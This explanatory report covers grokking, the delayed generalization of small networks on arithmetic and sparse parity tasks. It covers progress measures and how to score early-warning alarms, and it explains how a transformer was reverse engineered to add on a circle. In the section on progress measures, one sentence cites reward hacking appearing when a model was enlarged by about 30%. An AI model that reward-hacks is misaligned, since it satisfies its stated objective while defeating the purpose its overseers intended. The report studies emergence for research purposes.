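# Grokking and hidden progress measures: can sudden generalization be foreseen?

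## What grokking is, and what it would mean to foresee it

Grokking is delayed generalization in machine learning. A neural network fits its training examples but keeps failing on unseen ones, then begins to get those right after a long period of further training with little visible progress. Researchers at OpenAI first reported the effect in January 2022, in small networks learning tables of arithmetic. Several groups have since analyzed such networks and found internal quantities that change steadily during that period. It is still an open question how far these quantities can be used to predict the jump in performance, and how far they only help explain it afterward.

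### Training, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for good values for them. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers little probability and low when it gives them a lot. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Accuracy is a coarser score, the share of examples on which the network's most probable answer is right. A network with 100% accuracy can still lower its loss by putting more probability on answers it already gets right. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after training accuracy reaches 100%, and grokking happens during this period.

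People want a network to give good answers on new inputs, so researchers keep some examples out of training and measure test loss and test accuracy on them. Early on, training loss and test loss usually fall together. If training loss keeps falling while test loss climbs, the network is overfitting. This means it is learning peculiarities of its training examples, or in the extreme case memorizing the answers one by one, instead of learning a rule that would work on new inputs. Researchers usually stopped training at about that point, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

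A common countermeasure is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In symbols, each step replaces a weight w by

(1 − λ) · w − η · g

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. With λ at zero, only the loss moves the weights. With λ above zero, a weight dwindles unless the loss keeps renewing it, so a solution that needs large weights carries a running cost. The weight norm is a single number for the overall size of the weights: square every weight, add the squares, take the square root. A network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight norm of 5.

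### The run that nobody stopped

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, studied how networks fill in tables. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), with two layers and about 400,000 weights, on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is a fixed operation. The network saw part of the table of results and had to complete the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations.

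At first the team saw ordinary overfitting. Then the person training one network went on vacation and forgot to stop it, as Alethea Power told a conference audience later that year. According to Quanta Magazine, automatic testing alerted the rest of the team that the network had become accurate on equations it hadn't been trained on. They called the effect grokking, from the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

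The published example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100 and 100 leaves a remainder of 3. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed low until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so anyone following the usual practice of stopping when test loss rises would have ended the run long before the network generalized.

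In this run, Power and colleagues switched off weight decay and raised the training limit from their usual 100,000 steps to a million to show how late generalization can begin. Under the usual limit, they would have recorded the same network as a failure. The word "sudden" fits this curve only loosely, because accuracy climbs from chance to near-perfect somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, an interval that covers most of the run. A warning at step 300,000 could come well after the network first beats chance and well before it reaches 99% accuracy. Any claim to have foreseen the jump therefore has to specify beforehand which level of accuracy counts as the jump.

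The length of the wait depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. The team measured this on a different operation, the composition of rearrangements of five objects (the group S5). When training used around 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, five such cuts would multiply the wait by roughly five to eight. The time to fit the training data hardly depended on the amount of data and stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

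Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same dependence on the amount of training data in modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, here 113. Networks trained on 60% or more of the addition table generalized at once. At 30–50% they grokked, taking longer with less data. At 10% or 20% they had still not generalized after 40,000 steps.

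Grokking is a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen data long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and succeeding on unseen data. A network that abruptly improves on training and test data together has not grokked. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suspect that it can arise wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

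### Progress measures

While test accuracy is flat, the network may be making no useful progress until it finds a solution by chance, in which case there is nothing to observe beforehand. But something useful could also be building up that doesn't yet affect accuracy.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, argued that progress builds up before a network succeeds at sparse parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones at a few hidden positions in a longer string of bits is odd or even. They introduced the term "progress measure", defined as a single number that depends on the network's current weights and predicts how much longer it must train to succeed.

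Nanda and colleagues changed the emphasis when they applied the idea to grokking. Following them, this report defines a progress measure as a quantity computed during training that changes steadily before a sudden change in behavior and is causally linked to it. The causal link matters because the count of elapsed steps also rises smoothly before every jump but does not explain it. They make a similar point about the loss of language models, which falls smoothly as the models grow but does not explain why their scores on particular tasks jump.

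To establish the link, the group looked for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network's weights that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by deleting it and checking whether the network loses the corresponding ability. We can describe a network that groks as having a memorizing circuit, which stores training answers one by one, and a generalizing circuit, which computes the rule and so works on unseen inputs. Test accuracy can stay flat while the generalizing circuit gradually grows if the memorizing circuit still supplies the answers.

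The paper uses modular addition to study a broader problem, the abrupt appearance of new abilities as language models grow or train for longer. Some of these abilities are useful, but it also cites a case in which enlarging a model by as little as 30% brought on reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. A year earlier, one of the researchers had argued in a post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022), that such abrupt changes should be expected. Nobody could fully work out what happened inside a large model before such a change, so the group studied a one-layer network trained on modular addition, which also changes abruptly in run after run. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could test the network on every pair left out of training. The network was also small enough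 for them to work out that it adds by turning numbers into rotations of a circle.

The researchers hoped that measures developed on small networks could guide the search for measures on large ones, even if people only ever understand fragments of a large model. They considered this relatively plausible. Their measures moved well before the jump, but they acknowledged that they could not predict when it would happen, because they had no general way to tell at what value of the measures the jump would occur.

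That admission separates explanation from forecasting. A forecast is a statement, made before the jump by a rule fixed in advance, of whether or when the jump will come. Suppose a measure climbs from 0 to 1 over a run and the jump comes when it reaches 0.6. In hindsight, the climb explains the jump quite well. To forecast the jump in the next run, someone needs to know that 0.6 will be the critical level there too, or that the critical level depends on something they can observe in time. A measure may also be retrospective, meaning that researchers can define it only after studying the finished network. Such a measure can be smooth, causal and accurate about what happened, yet useless to someone watching an unfinished run.

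### Whether, when and what

To call a jump foreseeable is to run together at least three claims.

Whether a network groks at all often depends on its training settings. On modular addition, a network trained on 20% of the table will probably still be failing after 40,000 steps, while one trained on 30% will probably have grokked. A signal that only separates these two cases adds no information beyond the settings. The outcome is harder to predict in other cases. Power and colleagues got no generalization on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their training limit, even with 95% of the table, though a slightly simpler formula might not have seemed like a different kind of problem. In these experiments, "never" generalizing always means not generalizing within the steps allowed.

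Predicting when a network will generalize is harder, because the settings don't determine the timing. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. All five had finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but they generalized at different times. A formula that takes only the settings as input would have to predict the same time for all five. Predicting the differences requires information from the runs themselves, which an internal measure could provide.

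What a network will have learned is a separate question from when it will generalize. Two networks can reach the same test accuracy on modular addition by different computations. Quanta Magazine describes work at MIT that found two recognizable algorithms, nicknamed the clock and the pizza, and reports that varieties of these two made up about 40% of the algorithms the networks discovered. The team could not decipher the rest. Both named algorithms give correct sums, so the difference is harmless on this task, but it would matter if two solutions agreed on the test examples and disagreed elsewhere. In every grokking experiment, the researchers also chose the task and have a test for it, so even a perfect forecast of when that ability will appear would not help with an ability nobody had thought to test for.

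### How to score an alarm

A measure becomes a forecasting tool when it is paired with a rule, such as raising an alarm when the measure first exceeds 0.4. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) criticizes earlier work for offering many warning signs without scoring them under such rules, and calls the result "weather lore, not weather forecasting". The preprint's vocabulary is useful regardless of whether its results hold up.

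Suppose there are ten training runs of 50,000 steps each. Six grok, and the other four are negative runs, in which the capability never appears. Before any run starts, a researcher chooses an alarm rule and agrees not to change it.

| Run | Jump at step | Alarm at step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 9,000 | lead time 3,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 11,000 | lead time 4,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 13,000 | lead time 5,000 |
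| 4 | 20,000 | 18,000 | lead time 2,000 |
| 5 | 24,000 | none | miss |
| 6 | 30,000 | 31,000 | too late, no credit |
| 7 | none | none | correct silence |
| 8 | none | 22,000 | false alarm |
| 9 | none | none | correct silence |
| 10 | none | none | correct silence |

Lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the jump that follows. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs on which an alarm sounds. This rule gave warning of four of the six jumps, with lead times of 2,000 to 5,000 steps and a false-alarm rate of one in four. A run picked at random from the ten had a 60% chance of grokking. Of the five runs on which an alarm sounded before any jump, four (80%) went on to grok, so the alarm carried some information.

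A rule that raises an alarm at step 0 on every run would catch all six jumps, with lead times of 12,000 to 30,000 steps, far longer than the previous rule's. Each lead time is just the step at which the jump occurs. The rule would also raise an alarm on all four negative runs, so a run with an alarm would have a 60% chance of grokking, the same as before the alarm. If the four negative runs were left out, this rule would look better than the previous one on every count.

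An alarm at the opposite extreme goes off only as accuracy begins to climb. It can be right every time, and even rank the runs correctly from earliest to latest, while giving almost no lead time. So Howe asks for lead time to be reported alongside the ranking, at a capped false-alarm rate.

Four negative runs are very few, since an alarm that sounds on half of all negative runs would still stay silent on four in a row about 6% of the time. With five, the minimum Howe sets for each of the fitting and testing sets, the figure is about 3%. The reason the capability failed to appear also matters. The preprint distinguishes runs that ran out of steps, runs that settled into a wrong structure, and runs designed so that the capability could not form. An alarm on a run that merely ran out of steps may have been right. The OpenAI division network would have been such a case if its training had stopped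 at step 100,000.

Some published alarms come close to sounding on every run. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a test on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. With the lower of two thresholds, the alarm caught all five jumps, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but it also sounded on eleven of the twelve runs that never grokked (91.7%). Of the runs that set it off, 31% grokked, compared with 29% of all runs. With the higher threshold, the alarm sounded on only three of the twelve runs that never grokked, but it caught only two of the five jumps.

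## The proof that sparse parities are learned by hidden progress

The idea of progress measures came from work on sparse parity, a task simple enough that researchers can prove theorems about how a network learns it. A partly correct solution scores no better than a completely wrong one, so hidden progress seems unlikely at first.

### A task with no partial credit

In an (n, k) sparse parity task, each input is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits at k of the positions, and the learner doesn't know which k. The label is therefore +1 when an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 when an odd number are.

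In an example with n = 50 and k = 3, the relevant positions are 4, 17 and 32, and a learner guesses 4, 17 and 33. The product of its prediction and the label is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. The bits at positions 4 and 17 appear twice in this product and cancel, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. This leaves the product of bits 32 and 33, which is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. So a guess with two positions right is exactly 50% accurate, the same as a guess with none right. Of the 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, all but the correct one are 50% accurate.

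The difficulty is computational rather than a shortage of information. Each labeled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so twenty or so examples usually leave only the right one. But an algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data needs on the order of n^k averages, because almost every average is uninformative about almost every candidate. Barak and colleagues point out that gradient descent is essentially an algorithm of this kind when its gradients are imprecise. If every label is correct, a faster method is to treat the labels as a system of linear equations and solve it, but this breaks down when some labels are wrong. The networks still learned in trials where 49% of the labels had been flipped at random, so they were probably not solving those equations implicitly.

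### Two explanations for a flat curve

Networks trained on sparse parity typically stay at chance accuracy for a long time and then improve quickly. One explanation is random search, in which training moves the weights randomly until they happen to land near a solution. If so, a run that has failed for 50,000 steps is no closer to success than a new one. The rival explanation is that the network makes steady progress that doesn't yet show in the loss.

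To find out which is right, Barak and colleagues trained about 100 million networks, most of them tiny. Their fifteen main configurations included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with zigzag or wave-shaped responses, and a network that multiplies several weighted sums. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of four learning rates. That is a lenient standard, but success was very reliable when batches were large enough. Transformers also learned the task, though less robustly.

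The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k. This is evidence against a blind search through weight settings, which should take time exponential in n because the starting weights don't favor functions of only a few bits. It isn't evidence against a search through sets of k positions, whose number also grows roughly as n^k. The exponent got worse on larger inputs, so the n^O(k) scaling describes small instances and doesn't extend indefinitely under standard training.

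The distribution of finishing times is better evidence. A memoryless search is more likely to finish on its first try than on any other single try, and about 6.7% of such searches finish within a tenth of the median time, or about 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found no successes near the start and none dramatically faster than the median, though some runs were much slower.

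They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random examples. The loss curves and finishing times were much alike, whereas different starting weights gave quite different times. So the random variation between runs comes mostly from the starting weights and much less from the examples.

The team also tested whether each hidden unit was searching independently, in which case a network with r units should finish about r times sooner. They varied the width from 1 to 3 million units on inputs of 30, 40 and 50 bits, with k = 3 and 1,000 runs in each setting. Finishing times leveled off at large widths, and extra units mainly got rid of the slowest runs.

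Later papers nevertheless describe wide networks as searching in parallel. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), which draws on about 200,000 runs with fixed sets of sparse parity examples, found that large width can compensate for a small dataset. It attributes this to wide networks being more likely to contain "lottery ticket" neurons, whose starting weights let them find the relevant positions from fewer examples. This can be reconciled with the earlier result, because the million trials are evidence against a fresh random search at every step, not against the role of chance in the starting weights. If the starting weights largely determine when a network finishes learning, much of the information needed to predict that time exists before training begins, although extracting it might take as much computation as running the training.

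### How the gradient reveals the relevant positions

Accuracy doesn't improve when a guess is only partly right, so it isn't obvious how gradient descent could make steady progress. It can because the gradient measures something other than the accuracy of a guess.

Consider a single neuron that adds up all n bits with equal weights of 1. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Let the loss be minus the label times the output, so that the loss falls as the output comes to agree with the label. The slope of the loss for the weight on position i is then minus the average, over all inputs, of

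label × bit i × (1 if the sum is at least zero, otherwise 0).

If position i is relevant, bit i also appears in the label, so the two copies cancel and leave a product of k − 1 bits. If position i is irrelevant, nothing cancels and the product has k + 1 bits. The slope therefore measures how strongly this product correlates with a majority of the bits being +1. The correlation is stronger for the smaller product, so the relevant weights receive a stronger push. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, since a function's average correlations with products of bits are its Fourier coefficients.

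With n = 51 and k = 4, the proof's formulas give a slope of about 0.00115 in size for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one, a ratio of nearly 16. (With an odd k, both slopes are zero by symmetry unless the neuron adds a constant to its sum.) Both are tiny compared with the randomness of the data. It takes an average over about 380,000 examples to bring the random error down to the size of the larger slope, so the slope is undetectable in a batch of 32. But its effect on the weights is in a consistent direction and grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of random errors grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 times as many steps, the consistent part is 100 times larger and the random part only ten times larger, so the relevant weights eventually stand out from the rest.

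For ordinary two-layer networks, the team proved that training succeeds when k is even, the starting weights are all +1 or −1, and each batch contains somewhat more than n^k examples. With batches that large, the relevant positions show up after a single step. The theorem thus establishes that the gradient contains the answer, but the team left open the problem of proving that a network with ordinary batches accumulates the answer gradually. The evidence for gradual accumulation is experimental. The team calculated the gap exactly on small inputs and found it comparable in size for other common kinds of starting weights.

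### A plateau that follows from the equations

The proof of a plateau concerns a more artificial network, called a disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the n input positions into k equal blocks, and the task must have exactly one relevant position in each. The network takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the k sums. Training follows gradient flow, an idealization with infinitely small steps and gradients averaged over all possible inputs, so only the starting weights are random.

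In this setting the irrelevant weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time during which the error is 49% or worse is at least

1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2)).

The O hides a constant factor. As the inputs get longer, the share of training without visible improvement approaches 1. With k = 3, making the inputs 100 times longer reduces the bound on the remaining share to a tenth of its value. The result holds for typical random starting weights if the product of the relevant weights is positive, which is true half the time.

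The case k = 3 is easy to work through if all three relevant weights start at the same value v. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

dv/dt = v².

If v = 0.01 at t = 0, the solution is v = 1/(100 − t). The relevant bits affect the output through the product of the three weights, v³.

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Output signal v³ | Time left (1/v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 100 |
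| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By t = 50 the weight has doubled, and by t = 90 it has grown tenfold, but the signal in the output is still only 0.001. It then grows a thousandfold in the next nine units of time. Nothing special happens at t = 90. The same equation applies throughout, and the weights speed each other up as they grow. (At t = 100 the weight becomes infinite, because this loss can be lowered without limit.)

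The irrelevant weights add noise to each block, and whether the signal changes any answers depends on this noise. Suppose each block has about 10,000 positions and all weights start at 0.01 in size, so the noise in each block has a typical size of 1. Under the normal approximation used in the proof, the error is still 49% around t = 97, when v is about 0.35. It falls to 34% at t = 99 and about 6.5% at t = 99.5. The error therefore stays close to that of random guessing for roughly the first 97% of training.

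In this toy case, though, an observer who knows the equation can predict the jump. At t = 50, the error is still indistinguishable from 50%, but the observer can read off v = 0.02 and calculate that 50 units of time remain. This requires knowing in advance which weights are relevant and how fast they will grow. If k were 4 instead of 3, the rate would be v³, and the same reading would leave 1,250 units of time.

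The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. When Barak and colleagues used large batches to train a network with 1,000 hidden units that raise their input to the kth power, the error fell steadily from the start. They left open why progress wasn't hidden in this configuration.

### What can be seen during training

The researchers plotted three quantities to make the progress visible in ordinary networks. The most direct was the individual weights of a neuron. The weights at the relevant positions drift away from the rest while the loss is flat, and the loss starts to fall only once they have outgrown all the irrelevant ones. Another was the Fourier gap, which was positive at the start and grew during training in ten runs with a single wave-shaped neuron. The theory doesn't explain this growth. Both quantities show how the network learns, but the researchers had to know the hidden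 positions already to label a weight as relevant or compute the gap.

The last quantity was the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value, which can be computed without knowing the answer. It relies on the difference between drift and noise described above. If some weights are pushed consistently in one direction, the largest movement will eventually exceed what noise alone could produce. Barak and colleagues compared networks learning a parity with networks training on noise and found that the measure clearly distinguished the two, even during the flat part of the loss curve.

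This measure is the closest the paper comes to a usable warning signal. It could show that a network is learning something real, but the paper doesn't establish how the measure should change over a run or what value it reaches when the loss drops, and it doesn't test an alarm based on the measure. Its narrower aim was to refute a memoryless search. Any statistical relation between the measure and the time remaining is enough for that, but a forecast needs much more.

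There is also evidence that weight movement is not informative on every task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity. In the four runs they examined, the distance the weights moved from their starting values leveled off early, and the strength of the correct rule in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time of generalization, so neither gave useful warning. This isn't a direct test of the original measure, because Lin and Wang used the overall displacement of all the weights instead of the largest single movement. They also trained with strong weight decay, which moves weights whether or not anything useful is forming. Still, their displacement measure is closely related to the one that theory supports for sparse parities, and it did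 not help predict generalization on this parity task.

A network's outputs may show less hidden progress than its weights. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a very wide network on 100-bit inputs with six relevant positions. Its accuracy rose between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. During the rise, the network's predictions became correlated with the individual relevant bits, and these correlations faded with further training. An observer who didn't know which bits were relevant could look for the correlations by checking every input position. But they are strong only while accuracy is rising, so they would give little advance warning.

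The same team tested whether a much smaller network could learn from saved copies of the large one. They trained the small network first on the predictions of a copy from the beginning, middle or end of the rise, and then on those of the finished network. The small network reached 100% accuracy only with the copy from the middle, even though the copy from the beginning had already been trained for nearly ten million steps. The middle copy's predictions therefore contained usable information about the relevant positions that was missing from the finished network's predictions.

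Boaz Barak's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) uses the analogy of an athlete who jumps a little higher each week, but whose chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises abruptly. The athlete's progress is easy to measure because everyone knows that clearing a hurdle depends on height. Barak adds that we may not know how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before we have solved them. In sparse parity, the parts are the weights on the relevant positions, and only the person who set the task knows where those positions are.

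### Parity with and without grokking

Most of these results do not involve grokking as defined earlier. Barak and colleagues usually drew fresh random examples at every step, so the network had no fixed training set to memorize. Training and test error were therefore effectively the same, and both stayed near 50% before falling. The plateau cannot have been a period of overfitting, so hidden progress can produce a long wait followed by a quick rise in accuracy even without a memorizing circuit.

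Grokking appears when the network has to reuse a limited set of examples. The team trained a network with 100 hidden units on samples of various sizes, with various amounts of weight decay. Training and test performance stayed close together when there were plenty of examples, and training failed when there were too few. At sizes in between, with suitable weight decay, the network fitted its examples first and generalized much later. More weight decay let it generalize from smaller samples, but too much prevented it from learning at all. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), such a network can at first fit the sample with a dense solution that exploits accidental patterns in the irrelevant bits and misses the parity rule. The theorems above don't cover training on reused examples, because they assume either fresh examples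 or an average over all possible inputs.

Lin and Wang trained 508 networks on the same 550 examples of 50 bits with three relevant positions, changing only the random seed. They kept runs with at least 5,000 steps between fitting the training data and visible generalization, after which test accuracy had to rise quickly and without reversals to at least 95%. Only 24 runs (4.7%) qualified, and in these the weight norm also fell late in training. The other 484 did not necessarily fail to generalize, since a run could be excluded for generalizing too early or too unevenly. Selecting clean examples makes sense for studying how the transition happens, but testing an alarm only on those 24 runs would not show how it performs on the other 95%.

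## Reverse engineering of networks that learned modular addition

Whoever sets a sparse parity task knows which weights to watch, but a network could do modular addition in many ways, so researchers can't tell from the task alone what to watch. Nanda and colleagues therefore reverse engineered a trained network to find out how it added, then measured when that method had appeared during training.

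Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs (30%). Each step used every training pair, so one step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. They set weight decay to 1, which the training program multiplies by the learning rate of 0.001. Weight decay therefore shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, and a weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Training ran for 40,000 epochs. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalized after about 10,000.

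### Addition on a circle

Adding hours on a clock face is addition modulo 12. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The hour hand starts at 300 degrees and moves another 150, and the total of 450 degrees is the same position as 90. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees from the angle is the same as subtracting 12 from the hour.

The network does the same with 113 positions instead of 12. The simplest arrangement gives the number 1 an angle of 1/113 of a turn, the number 2 twice that, and so on. The number 1 can also have an angle of k/113 of a turn, for any whole number k from 1 to 112. Counting from 0 to 113 then takes you around the circle k times, so k is called the frequency. No two numbers from 0 to 112 share a position, because 113 is prime. Frequencies k and 113 − k are mirror images of each other, so there are 56 different ones. This network used five of them (14, 35, 41,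 42 and 52), which the researchers call its key frequencies.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, the number 60 has an angle of 156.1 degrees and 70 has an angle of 242.1 degrees. These add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same position as 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17.

A network can't add angles directly, but it can combine their cosines and sines. For every number it stores a list of 128 values, called an embedding. Training shapes these lists until they contain the cosine and sine of the number's angle at each key frequency. The cosine and sine of the sum then follow from two identities:

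cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 60 and 70 at frequency 14, the first identity gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884), or about 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees.

The products are harder to compute, since most of a network's operations are weighted sums. An attention head can compute them because it multiplies information from the inputs by proportions that also depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads did this, each at a single frequency, while the other two strengthened the signals at all five. The neurons completed the calculation.

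The last step compares the result with all 113 possible answers. Each answer gets a logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. For a candidate answer c at frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc).

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the output weights can store them and the network needs only a weighted sum to compute the score for c. This score is 1 when c is the correct answer and lower for every other c.

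A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, changing the answer by 8 rotates the angle by 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network separates them more clearly by adding the scores at several frequencies, which all reach their maximum together only at the correct answer.

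| Distance from correct answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If the five frequencies have equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbors score about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, at about 2.59, are 16 places away on either side. In the real network, frequencies 42 and 52 carried roughly one and a half times as much weight as the other three.

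### Evidence that the network adds this way

Early in the project, researcher Tom Lieberum noticed that values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. A Fourier transform splits such a pattern into waves and gives the strength of each frequency. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial strength in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A network that stored answers one by one would be unlikely to use so few frequencies.

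Regular waves could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers traced how the network used them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced the weights between the neurons and the logits with an error below 0.55%. The cosine and sine of w(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along the ten corresponding directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the cosines and sines of one frequency. The algorithm's predicted scores explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

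The group then ran ablations, which means deleting or replacing parts of a network and measuring the loss again.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on a + b | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
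| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last change made the network worse than blind guessing, which gives all 113 answers the same probability and has a loss of 4.73. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Three of the changes improved the network, so what they removed had, on balance, been interfering with the answers.

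The analysis also held for four more networks that differed only in their random seed. Their key frequencies differed: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first network; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. Deleting a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Anyone who has the list of key frequencies can repeat these ablations on copies of the network saved during training. Nanda and colleagues turned two of the ablations into progress measures.

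Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the addition circuit contributes to its answers. To compute it, the researchers run a saved copy of the network on all 12,769 pairs and split its logits into waves in a and b. They keep a constant and the 20 terms that make up the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at the five key frequencies (four products for each frequency), set everything else to zero, and measure the loss of what remains. A low restricted loss means the circuit would give good answers by itself.

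Excluded loss uses the opposite deletion. The researchers remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs alone. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so this deletion should hardly affect a network that relies on memorization. But it destroys the answers of a network that computes them with the addition circuit. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit, while ordinary training loss stays low.

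The group also tracked a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when a few people have almost all of it. Here it measures how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights.

| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | high | falls | high | almost flat |
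| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | flat and high | rises | starts to fall | rises slowly |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling | rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, because the network isn't yet using the frequencies that the researchers remove. For the next 8,000 epochs, ordinary training and test loss stay flat while excluded loss climbs, so the network is gradually replacing memorized training answers with ones computed by the addition circuit. Its weights also shrink, which suggests that weight decay drives this change, since the addition circuit can give equally good answers with smaller weights.

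Test performance jumps only in the cleanup phase, after the circuit has formed, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that were interfering with the network's output on unseen pairs. Before that phase, deleting everything except the key frequencies already improved accuracy on unseen pairs, so the ability existed before ordinary tests could detect it.

The circuit is not quite finished when cleanup begins. Restricted loss bends at about the point where grokking begins and keeps falling through cleanup, so the circuit is still improving relative to the noise while the memorized answers disappear. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the circuit's growth accelerates because each part becomes more useful as the others improve. The weights in the sparse parity example accelerate in the same way.

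They also trained networks without weight decay. In the one run they plotted, the network did not grok and a version of excluded loss did not rise. This is encouraging, since a good measure should not indicate progress when nothing useful is forming, but one run is very little evidence about how often false alarms occur.

### What an observer could have measured in time

Restricted loss begins to fall before test loss does, but computing it requires the key frequencies, which came from the finished network. An observer at epoch 5,000 of a new run would not have these frequencies and so could not use the loss as an early warning. A list from an earlier run would be of little use, since the main network shares one key frequency with each of two other seeds and none with the remaining two. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and the five networks did not all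 use the same number. A run that never generalizes has no finished circuit from which to read the frequencies, so the two losses in their original form are undefined on the runs needed to count false alarms.

Nanda and colleagues mention a way around part of this problem in a footnote. At each point in training, one can compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. They describe the resulting curves as broadly similar to the others but don't show them. This version doesn't need a list of frequencies from the end of the run, but it still requires knowing that networks of this type add with waves, which the group learned by dissecting a network that had already grokked. The objection that these measures are retrospective therefore applies fully to the first network anyone studies on a task, but less to later networks on the same task.

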